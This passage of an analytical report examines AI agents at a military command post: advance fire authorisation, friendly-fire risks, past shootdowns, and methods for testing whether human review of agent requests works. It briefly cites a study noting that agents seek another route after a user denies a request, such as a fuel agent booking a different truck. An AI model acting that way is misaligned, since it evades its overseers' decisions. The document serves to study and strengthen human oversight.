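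The supervision condition is hard to apply to the missile. An operator with five seconds may be able to stop the fourth shot but not the first, so whether the gun qualifies depends on how much damage the earlier shots could do. "Materiel" is also an awkward limit, because a helicopter is equipment with people inside. The order above avoids this problem by requiring approval for anything that could carry a crew.

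The exemption could change when the Pentagon publishes the update that President Trump ordered in June. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* considers treating the whole sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. The rules might then cover the agents at the post that identify objects and assign them to guns, as well as the guns themselves.

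### Is advance authorisation human control?

American policy requires human judgment about how, when, where and why a weapon will be used, according to the Congressional Research Service. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that the word "loop" implies continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack, and that the human act that carries accountability is authorising force before a weapon is deployed.

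Supporters can also argue that preparing the order in advance can lead to a better decision, because the commander has time to check flight plans, consult a lawyer and ask what could go wrong, while an operator with five seconds does not. Responsibility is also clear, because U.S. Army doctrine lets commanders delegate authority but never responsibility.

The objection is that the commander approves a description and never sees the object that matches it. A human gun crew working under the same status still looks at the aircraft before it fires, as U.S. Army short-range crews must, but if an agent fires instead, nobody looks. This weakens the comparison with ordinary weapons orders, which have always relied on a person at the gun who might notice that something is wrong.

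Critics also worry about who controls the limits. Advance authorisations are easy to extend, particularly when operators must keep attending to a narrow one. The Pentagon's exemption grew between 2012 and 2023, which gives this worry some support. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard's human rights clinic called for transparent reviews, limited use of waivers, and prohibitions in national law and policy.

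Part of the disagreement is about principle. Someone who believes that a human must judge each use of force will reject even an order that never leads to a mistake. Much of the rest depends on facts that a commander can examine, especially how often the description will match something the commander would have spared. Suppose, for illustration, that one drone engagement in 200 is a mistake and that agents carry out 100 an hour. A two-hour order would then lead to one wrong shot on average. If the commander knows and accepts that number before signing, the authorisation is a real decision about the use of force rather than just a decision to switch the system on.

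Whether to authorise fire in advance also depends on whether a stop can take effect before serious harm occurs, and whether people could be inside the target. Advance authorisation is easiest to justify for a shell on course for the post, because almost nothing harmless follows the same path. It is harder to justify for drones, and should lapse whenever friendly drones enter the zone. An unidentified aircraft that could carry people should stay in consent mode even during a raid.

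## Preventing friendly fire between uncoordinated agents

The command post's order for drones assumes that its guns know where the friendly drones are. If they don't, the result can be fratricide, an attack by a force on its own side or its allies, even though every agent has obeyed its rules. Two agents at the post could cause it like this (all figures illustrative):

1. A drone is carrying blood from a hospital to the post at 30 metres a second. An evacuation agent learns that artillery is hitting the planned route and, as its rules allow, gives the drone another one. The evacuation operator sees the change and does not object.
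2. The fires agents receive the positions of friendly drones 40 seconds late. In that time the drone flies 1.2 km, so their picture still shows it on the old route, and the airspace it has just entered looks empty.
3. A gun's radar detects an object there. The fires agent looks for a friendly drone within 500 metres of the object, finds none and treats it as a new arrival.
4. The gun sends a coded radio challenge. A hill blocks the signal, and the drone does not reply.
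5. The object now matches the commander's order, which covers drones heading for the post without a friendly identification code. The fires agent shoots it down.

Neither agent was in doubt at any point, so neither asked a human.

The first cause was stale data. A friendly drone can move away from its recorded position by up to its speed multiplied by the age of the data. If the data had been ten seconds old, the gap would have been 300 metres and the fires agent would have found the match. Searching within 1.2 km would also have found it, but that circle has almost six times the area of the 500-metre one, and any enemy drone inside it could be mistaken for a friendly one.

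Identification then failed as well. Air defences exchange coded signals with friendly planes, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF), as MIT Technology Review explains. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is poor evidence that it is hostile, because a hill may have blocked the signal or the transponder may be broken.

The agents' goals also conflicted. One had to deliver blood quickly, the other had to let nothing hostile through, and neither counted harm to the other's task as a loss. Finally, different people had approved the two tasks. The evacuation operator approved a route on a map that showed no guns, and the commander signed an order for the guns that listed no flights. Each approval was reasonable, but nobody had approved flying that drone past those guns.

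### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Human crews have shot down friendly aircraft for similar reasons. No public account of the incidents in 2003, 2024 and 2026 attributes a shot to a software agent, although the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems automate much of the work.

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The pilot of a US Navy F/A-18C died in a similar incident on 2 April (FlightGlobal, 2004). CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, found that the Tornado's IFF transponder had failed. It found no negligence, and the Patriot crew had followed its procedures and fired in what it believed was self-defence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A British report, as The Register (2004) described it, also pointed to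 inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the aircraft.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. The batteries' task was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but they had no general air-defence role. Yet they engaged one of the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Limiting the batteries to missiles did not protect the aircraft once the system had misclassified them.

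The board found that the IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Coordination was also weak, and a battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with a poor connection even to its own battalion headquarters. The board did not list overload as a shortfall, and the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days. But the operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had weakened.

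In a third incident, a Patriot battery targeted an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired on its radar. This is the closest real precedent for a clash between two agents, because the pilot fired in response to a friendly system's action.

Commanders then barred Patriot crews from using fully automatic modes and told pilots to use a more reliable, unencrypted form of IFF, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*.

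### USS Gettysburg in 2024

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s near the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected, and the second passed just behind the other jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile fired by Yemen's Houthi rebels.

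Several means of identification had failed at the same time. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had dropped out repeatedly. The ship's IFF was faulty, and the shift that took over while the jets were returning did not know this, according to The Washington Times (2025). The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. Some of the crew believed that every friendly aircraft was already back, and a person or a system had tagged the two jets as "unknown".

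Coordination had broken down before that night. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and took no part in planning that day's strike on the Houthis. The air defence plan had not reached every unit. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites as causes a lack of joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning crew members willing to challenge a mistake.

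Some evidence suggests the crew was also overloaded. The Houthis struck back sooner than the crew expected, and the investigation found that "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the sailors on watch to understand events, according to Task & Purpose. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but almost five minutes passed before the battle watch captain gave the order to stop.

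The investigators still held the ship's captain responsible, calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to the crew (Breaking Defense, 2025). In the Tornado case, CENTCOM had cleared the Patriot crew because the crew followed its procedures. An agent that shoots within its order is like that crew, so the people who wrote and signed the order have to answer for the result.

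### Kuwait and Hormuz in 2026

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. The official account, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), states that Kuwaiti air defences shot the jets down by mistake and that the cause was under investigation. It does not specify whether the missiles came from the ground or an aircraft.

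Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the episode suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 of shooting down the F-15s and no longer considered ground fire the leading theory. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal also blamed an F/A-18. These unofficial accounts may be compatible with CENTCOM's, since fighters can be part of a country's air defences. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still cited CENTCOM's March report for the loss, which suggests that no fuller official finding was public by then.

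Identification clearly failed over Kuwait, but the reason is not public. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. A former Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot who gets no friendly reply should identify the aircraft by sight, and that a missing code does not justify an attack. Poor coordination between two countries' forces could plausibly have caused the failure, but nobody has established that it did. Kuwait was under attack at the time, and an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers there the day before. This suggests the Kuwaiti forces were under pressure, but it doesn't show that pressure caused the mistake.

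Even less is certain about the American F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reported that people familiar with the initial review believed another American fighter had shot it down. The pilot survived, and CENTCOM has said only that the exact cause is under investigation. An earlier Washington Post report said an Iranian missile was the likely cause, according to World Israel News' *‘WSJ’: US probing whether friendly fire downed F-16 near Hormuz* (2026). Iran's armed forces blamed another American F-16, while a semi-official Iranian news agency credited the Iranian army, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter*.

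Investigators had not ruled out mechanical failure either, so the crash cannot yet support any conclusion about identification, coordination or overload. However, an unnamed American official quoted in International Business Times UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026) said near misses between friendly forces in the strait were common. American forces there get close to drones and missiles in flight, "so it's hard to tell what's what".

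### Safeguards and how each can fail

The staff should start with a shared picture of the airspace that shows the age of every track, because the other safeguards depend on it. Around each friendly drone, the software draws a circle whose radius is the drone's speed times the age of its last position. A fires agent may treat airspace as empty only if no circle reaches it. In the example, the blood drone's circle would have had a radius of 1.2 km and reached the object on the gun's radar.

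If the link fails, the circles keep growing. After five minutes without data, the blood drone's circle has a radius of 9 km, and the guns can no longer rule out a friendly drone anywhere in their 5 km zone (illustrative figures). The picture is also wrong if an aircraft is missing from it, because the software can't draw a circle around an aircraft it doesn't know about. The crew of the Gettysburg made this kind of mistake when they believed all the friendly jets were back. The screen should show whether each source of data is working, so that a new shift can see at once if IFF is down.

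Reservations let agents settle a conflict before the drone changes course. The evacuation agent uses a shared ledger, like the one for trucks, to claim a corridor for a set time. The drone may not enter until every gun covering the corridor has acknowledged the claim. The guns then do not fire into it. The Defense Science Board recommended similar safe return corridors for aircraft.

Corridors leave gaps in the defence. The blood drone takes 167 seconds to fly the last 5 km to the post. With a minute's margin for each flight, ten flights an hour would stop guns firing into a corridor for about 38 minutes of every hour (illustrative), and an enemy who noticed could send drones along it. A headwind could also keep the drone in the corridor after its claim has expired. A gun without a link can't acknowledge a new claim, so the staff should load a list of fixed corridors and opening times into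 every gun and drone in advance.

A conflict hold covers cases the reservations miss. If a gun's target lies inside a friendly drone's circle or a reserved corridor, the gun may not fire until a person or software resolves the conflict. Software can sometimes do this by ordering the friendly drone to turn and checking whether the object on the radar turns too.

But a hold can leave people undefended. In the earlier illustrative example, the incoming drone allowed 60 seconds for a decision, and a longer hold may let it reach the post. Each hold should therefore apply to one object instead of a whole gun, and it needs a time limit and a default action. The commander might decide that when time runs out, the gun shoots if the friendly aircraft at risk is a blood drone, but keeps holding if it could have people aboard.

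The incoming missile left only five seconds (illustrative), so the commander may want to exempt missiles from holds. But an aircraft that the software mislabels as a missile, as in the 2003 shootdowns, would then lose the hold's protection. The exemption should therefore apply only when the object's measured path is one that no aircraft could fly. A shell or a ballistic missile would qualify, but a cruise missile flies much like a jet, so it would still trigger a hold that nobody has time to resolve. If cruise missiles are a serious threat, the commander may have to keep friendly jets out of the zone.

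A hold order can't reach a gun that has lost its link, and both firing and holding fire by default are risky, as they were with the unidentified aircraft. One compromise is to close the airspace within 3 km of the post to friendly drones at all times, and let guns without a link shoot at drones only there. As an illustration, if an enemy drone needs 60 seconds to fly those 3 km and a gun needs 40 seconds to identify and intercept it, the gun has enough time. Drones carrying blood would have to land outside the closed area, and the blood would go the rest of the way by road.

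Each zone also needs one person with authority over both the flights and the fire in it. At the post, the air-defence officer could then refuse the blood drone's new route or warn the guns to expect it. This arrangement is weakest when a drone crosses into another zone or when one shift hands over to the next. It also makes one person a bottleneck, and a zone that two countries share may need an agreement between their governments. If the link to that person fails, a deputy inside the zone has to take over. Even someone with full authority can act on bad information, as happened on the Gettysburg, which was in charge of air defence for the carrier's group.

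When a conflict still needs a human decision, the software should combine the two agents' requests into one and send it to whoever has authority over the zone. Otherwise, one operator could approve a friendly drone's route while another approved a shot at it. The joint request should show the object, the drone's last known position and how old that position is, each agent's proposed action, and how many seconds remain before the default action.

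A joint request takes longer to read. If an answer takes 45 seconds instead of 20, the operator can resolve only one conflict in the 60 seconds available (illustrative figures). The software also has to detect a conflict before it can send a joint request. In the example, the fires agent detected an unknown object in empty airspace, so without the age of each track the software would never have sent one. If jamming cuts the link between the two agents, neither has access to the other's request.

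Jamming can disable the shared picture, new reservations, hold orders and joint requests at once, so the staff would be wrong to multiply the safeguards' failure rates together as if each failed independently. Fixed corridors, the closed ring and the expiry time on the commander's order need no communications link, which makes them more valuable than they appear when everything works.

### How rare errors add up

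Some errors will get past every safeguard, and guns that fire often enough will eventually make one. If *p* is the chance that an engagement hits a friendly aircraft and *n* is the number of engagements, the chance of at least one such hit is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance of error per engagement (illustrative) | 100 engagements | 1,000 engagements | 10,000 engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
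| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

The commander's order covers 200 objects an hour during an attack, so the post would reach 1,000 engagements after five hours of attack (illustrative). At an error rate of 0.1%, the post would by then more likely than not have shot down something friendly.

Even fairly good identification can produce that rate. Suppose one in 50 objects that reach the guns is a friendly aircraft, and the guns fail to identify one in 20 of those aircraft. About one engagement in 1,000 would then hit a friendly aircraft.

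The rate also depends heavily on how many friendly aircraft are flying. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in Iraq in 2003, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile that the Patriots engaged. If the Patriots had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile (an illustrative rate), they would have had four false targets alongside nine real ones. The Defense Science Board similarly noted that, with up to 60 Patriot units watching, there could have been millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could kill someone. It considered the Patriot's automatic protocol suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to skies with many friendly aircraft.

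### Why shared software makes errors cluster

The formula assumes that one error does not make another more likely. Guns that run the same software break this assumption because they share its faults. A fault can also make one gun repeat its mistake. The Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets within about a minute and targeted a third. According to The War Zone, a Navy officer told reporters that the software problem affecting the ship's IFF was "across the board" rather than limited to cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, which the Gettysburg shares with many other warships.

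Clustered errors can change the risk without changing the average error rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the post fights ten raids with 100 engagements in each. If errors are independent and the rate is 0.1%, the expected loss is one friendly aircraft, and the chance of losing at least one is 63%. Now suppose errors come only from a shared fault, which has a 1% chance of appearing in any raid and makes 10% of that raid's engagements hit friendly aircraft. The expected loss is still one, and the chance of any loss falls to just under 10%. But if the fault appears, the post loses about ten aircraft in a single raid.

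A clean record is also much weaker evidence when errors cluster. In the second case, the post would have a 91% chance of completing nine raids (900 engagements) without an error. The earlier 3/*n* rule would then put the highest plausible error rate at 0.33%, even though the rate is 10% whenever the fault appears (illustrative figures).

A quick stop matters more when errors cluster, because the first wrong shot is a sign that others will follow. At 200 engagements an hour, a five-minute delay like the one in the Gettysburg case would allow about 16 more engagements (illustrative). The commander could order every gun with the same software to stop after one suspected hit on a friendly aircraft. That would leave the post exposed during a raid, so some guns should run different identification software or an older version. The staff should also avoid updating every gun on the same day. But different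 software helps little if all the guns get the positions of friendly drones from the same late feed.

### Senator Gallego's questions

On 12 June, a week after President Trump ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risk that a rushed update would lead to friendly fire (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). In the first of six questions, Gallego asked how the new directive will prevent friendly fire against American personnel. The question covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations from AI systems, so it also applies to agents that only advise a commander.

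Gallego also asked two questions about enemies who cause friendly fire on purpose. The first was whether the Pentagon had assessed if adversaries might use incidents with autonomous weapons to make the United States lose its bases and overflight rights in allied countries. The second was how the Pentagon was balancing rapid adoption against the risk of manipulation designed to cause such incidents. At the command post, an enemy could try to cause one by jamming the blood drone's transponder or delaying the position data sent to the guns. The remaining questions cover safeguards for civilians in host countries, staff to deal with civilian harm, and whether allies are briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory.

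Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, and it is unclear whether Hegseth replied. Until the Pentagon publishes the new directive, nobody outside the government can check what it requires to prevent friendly fire.

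## Testing whether human review works

Most of the command post's safeguards end with a request to a human, so they fail if that person approves it without checking. Operators may begin by reading every request, find that nearly all are sound, and start approving them by habit. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. Another is loss of vigilance, because attention drifts when almost nothing goes wrong. Time pressure also cuts checks short, and a lack of information can make a proper check impossible even when the operator has enough time.

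These causes often combine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agent incidents and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, some to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A fuel request that says only "approve route 14" has the same fault if route 14 crosses a damaged bridge.

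### Do people follow wrong advice?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for automation bias. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested.

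People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The figure peaked at 25% among people who knew somewhat more and fell to 16% among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators defer to agents more, although people who know more about AI may also differ in other ways. Changing an answer was sometimes correct, so these figures are not error rates.

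Soldiers may do better than the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all trials in the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% and civilians in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, cadets had about an 8% chance of following it and civilians about 18%, according to a statistical model.

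Both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which can be just as dangerous. In 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the Aegis system's correct identification of it, according to Kahn and colleagues. A test of human review should count the sound requests operators refuse as well as the wrong ones they approve.

A 12-minute survey can't show how cadets would perform in the sixth hour of a shift. It also measured only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they noticed problems the system didn't flag.

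Some evidence suggests that people check more carefully when the work matters to them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own field. The same was true of three of the nine, which found much weaker evidence of bias than the other six. Many participants in those six were paid online workers with no stake in the answer.

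### Why trained crews stop checking

Patriot crews trusted the system too much, even though they were trained soldiers doing their real job. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains why. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on air defence for more than 35 years and led the Army's effort to improve crews' vigilance after the 2003 shootdowns.

A general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks no one can reliably do that. A long run of successes makes operators complacent, and people who only monitor a system are slower to notice a fault and take back control.

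Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown also shows how a human check can fail for lack of information. After a Patriot destroyed the British Tornado, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the automatic system fired. When a false missile track appeared, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order caused a launch. The officer either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

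Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Before the war, crews had qualified largely through rote drills. The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. This is one insider's judgment, given without error rates, but it is a good reason not to rely on rehearsed tests, which operators can pass by knowing the script.

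### How people review software agents

Programmers change how they review software agents as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

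*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. They also objected to its work after about 46% of prompts, so people who rarely interrupt an agent may still check its results. Neither study shows how many mistakes users missed.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of whether human reviewers catch dangerous actions. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers approve an agent's actions, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts.

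Anthropic's automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the share to 89.6%. However, the company published these results to justify replacing manual approval with the automated check, and the testers were not risking their own work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Human reviewers did much better in another experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). People who reviewed an agent's actions as it worked approved 96 of the 238 that went beyond its task, refusing about 60%. Because the 14% and 60% results are so far apart, a command post has to measure how well its own operators review requests.

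### Can the number of targets make approval meaningless?

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that Ukraine may keep human control in name after the conditions for it have gone. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera footage. Humans still validate the targets, but the article questions at what point analysts become too exhausted for their validation to be a real check.

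Whether analysts can properly check all 12,000 targets in a week depends on how long a real check takes and how many analysts there are, and the article gives neither figure. Suppose each analyst spends 28 hours a week checking targets. If a check takes two minutes, 15 analysts could handle all 12,000. If it takes 30 minutes, because someone has to look for civilians and compare other sources, the army would need more than 200 analysts. An army that has 15 analysts and needs 30-minute checks has the problem the article describes.

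The article adds that observers have already seen rubber-stamping in Gaza, but the evidence for this is disputed. Kahn and colleagues think early reports were probably wrong to say that operators had only seconds to review targets suggested by Israel's Lavender system. They attribute the system's use to the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the important decision was the commanders' choice of threshold, which slower review of each target would not have changed.

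### The planning sprint at Nellis

Good proposals can also weaken review. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of short experiments in which software teams built planning tools for military operators. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* describes the third experiment, held at the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis in Las Vegas. The best AI tool produced options in under a minute, and 97% of them were viable and tactically valid. Humans typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

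The comparison favours the software in several ways. The 97% figure is the best tool's result, not the average. A War on the Rocks essay on military headquarters reports that the vendor had cleaned and standardised the data before the software received the problem. Staff also added the effects of weather by hand, because the simulation could not fully include them. A "viable" plan was one that could work within limits such as fuel, not necessarily the best one. One operator described some of the output as "80% solutions".

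AI tools did less well in an earlier sprint. They wrote ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff wrote three in 16 minutes, but some of the AI plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, a general said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

When 48% of plans are viable, a reviewer finds a bad one about every second time. When 97% are viable, the reviewer reads an average of 33 plans to find a bad one and has a 74% chance of finding nothing wrong in a batch of ten, so checking soon seems like wasted effort. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found more automation-bias errors when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Polished writing makes the problem worse because it can hide a weak assumption.

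Reviewers are also under pressure because software can produce solutions faster than people can read them. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* reports that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If a person spent 30 seconds reading each solution, one vendor's set would take more than 50 hours.

Better proposals can still be safer overall, even if nobody checks them. If a careful reviewer catches 90% (an illustrative rate) of the 52 bad plans among 100 human ones, about five get through. If nobody checks 100 AI plans that are 97% viable, three bad ones get through. The danger is that the AI's accuracy could drop, perhaps because an enemy has supplied false data. If it drops to 70% and the reviewer has stopped checking, 30 bad plans get through.

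### Planting wrong requests

The staff can find out whether operators still check by sending them requests that are known to be wrong:

1. People outside the shift write the wrong requests and change them for every test. Each should contain a fault that an operator could find with the information on the screen, such as a hospital without a surgeon or an out-of-date position. The writers also include sound requests that look odd, to measure wrongful refusals.
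2. Software marks the planted requests invisibly and blocks them from taking effect if an operator approves them. For weapons, the staff should use a simulator, because a failure of the block could fire a real gun.
3. The staff mix the requests into a quiet shift and record the share caught. They repeat this at higher loads, and both early and late in a shift.
4. They simulate an attack, with 370 requests an hour (illustrative). Some surges should consist of harmless requests with one dangerous request near the end, since an enemy could use the same trick.
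5. They cut communications, check that each agent follows its default action, and then restore the link. After a 20-minute cut at 200 requests an hour, about 67 would be waiting (illustrative). One of them should be a planted request that was sound before the cut but no longer is.
6. They practise a shift handover. For example, they tell the outgoing shift that a sensor is faulty, then send the incoming shift a request that relies on it. The Gettysburg's crew failed at this kind of handover.

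Some tests should involve no request. For example, the staff could report a fuel delivery as complete while the depot's gauge stays low, and see whether anyone notices. For veto mode, the staff should measure how many wrong actions operators stop before the window closes.

The staff should also watch what an agent does after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, notes that agents try to find another way when a user denies a request. A fuel agent that is refused one truck might book another from the same company.

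### What the results can show

Suppose the post receives 200 requests an hour, 1% of them are wrong, and operators catch 60% of the wrong ones. On average, two wrong requests arrive each hour and operators approve 0.8 of them, or about 19 a day. The next table shows how that number changes with fatigue or an attack.

| Situation (all figures illustrative) | Requests per hour | Wrong requests | Share caught | Wrong approvals per hour |
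|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy hour | 200 | 2 | 60% | 0.8 |
| Busy hour, tired operators | 200 | 2 | 20% | 1.6 |
| Attack | 370 | 3.7 | 30% | 2.6 |

During the attack, the number of requests less than doubles, but the number of wrong approvals more than triples because operators also catch a smaller share of the requests they should reject. A test on a quiet day would not show this drop.

Operators who catch all 60 planted errors may still miss up to 5% of wrong requests (at 95% confidence, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to agents' records). If two wrong requests arrive every hour, around the clock, operators could approve more than two a day.

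The result also applies to the group rather than to each operator. If six operators each catch all ten of their planted errors, any one of them could still have a miss rate of up to 26%. If the group catches 36 of 60, its true catch rate is probably between 47% and 71%. Comparing quiet and busy periods also takes many tests. If the group catches 54 of 60 errors in quiet periods and 45 of 60 in busy ones, the measured drop is 15 percentage points, but the true drop could be anywhere from about 2 to 28.

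At four planted errors an hour, the staff would need 15 hours to plant 60. The planted errors would also raise the share of wrong requests from 1% to about 3% (illustrative), which might make operators more alert than usual. The test would then overstate how well they normally check. The staff can reduce this effect by planting fewer errors an hour over a longer period.

### Warning signs in the logs and what to do

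Between tests, the staff can search the logs for signs of where review may be failing. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so the staff should check before acting.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to check | Remedy if review is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers come too fast for anyone to have read the request | The operator has just settled the same question | Compare the share of planted errors caught in fast and slow answers | Fewer requests |
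| Operators approve nearly 100% | The agent is nearly always right | Plant errors of the same kind | Fewer requests, or report mode if mistakes do little harm |
| Nobody ever uses a veto | No action needed stopping | Plant wrong actions and count the vetoes | Consent mode if mistakes do serious harm, otherwise report mode |
| Requests expire unanswered | The agent found its own answer | Compare expiries with how busy operators were | More operators |
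| Planted errors pass even in quiet hours | The screen hid the fault | Ask operators what they could see | A better display, or less authority for the agents |

A 120-word request takes about 30 seconds to read at 240 words a minute (illustrative), so a five-second answer is worth checking. The approval rate is harder to interpret, because when 1% of requests are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99% and someone who reads nothing approves 100%. Vetoes are more informative when there are many actions. If ten of 1,000 actions were wrong and operators had a 60% chance of catching each error, the chance of no vetoes would be only about 0.01% (illustrative).

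Approvals are also weak evidence that an agent should get more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. In the table of decision rights, reviewers found two errors in 600 checked decisions by the agent that reroutes fuel trucks (illustrative). If they caught only 14% of errors, the agent probably made about 14 errors in those decisions.

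Sending operators fewer requests can improve safety. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who became less reliable after 25 reviews. 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% when software sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. Turan assumed how quickly reviewers tire instead of measuring it, so the post should plant errors at several workloads to find how many requests to send its own operators.

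Operators can also review a whole plan instead of each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this among the alternatives to simple approval, along with flagging irreversible actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its requests for permission. Some of those rejections may reflect users' tastes rather than mistakes in the plans, but they suggest that people read the plans. An operator at the post could approve a night's fuel deliveries together, with a warning beside any that would use up a reserve.

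Adding operators helps when requests expire or when operators catch a smaller share of errors as their load rises. It helps much less when operators are bored. In that case, shorter turns at the screen are more promising, as are regular planted errors, which give operators something to find.

When there is too little time for a real check, it makes sense to let a system act without a human approving each action. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor destroys incoming drones this way, according to The Cipher Brief. But rules written in advance can also be wrong. In an analysis of 94 participants in the permission-policy experiment, those who wrote rules beforehand blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed actions as they came up. The post's staff should therefore also test the commander's firing order by running recorded flights through it and counting the friendly aircraft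 it would have let the guns shoot.

If operators miss planted errors even with enough time and a clear display, their approval gives little protection. The commander should then reduce what agents may do or propose. For example, agents could stop proposing transfers of ammunition reserves, and a staff officer could work out each transfer from the original reports instead.
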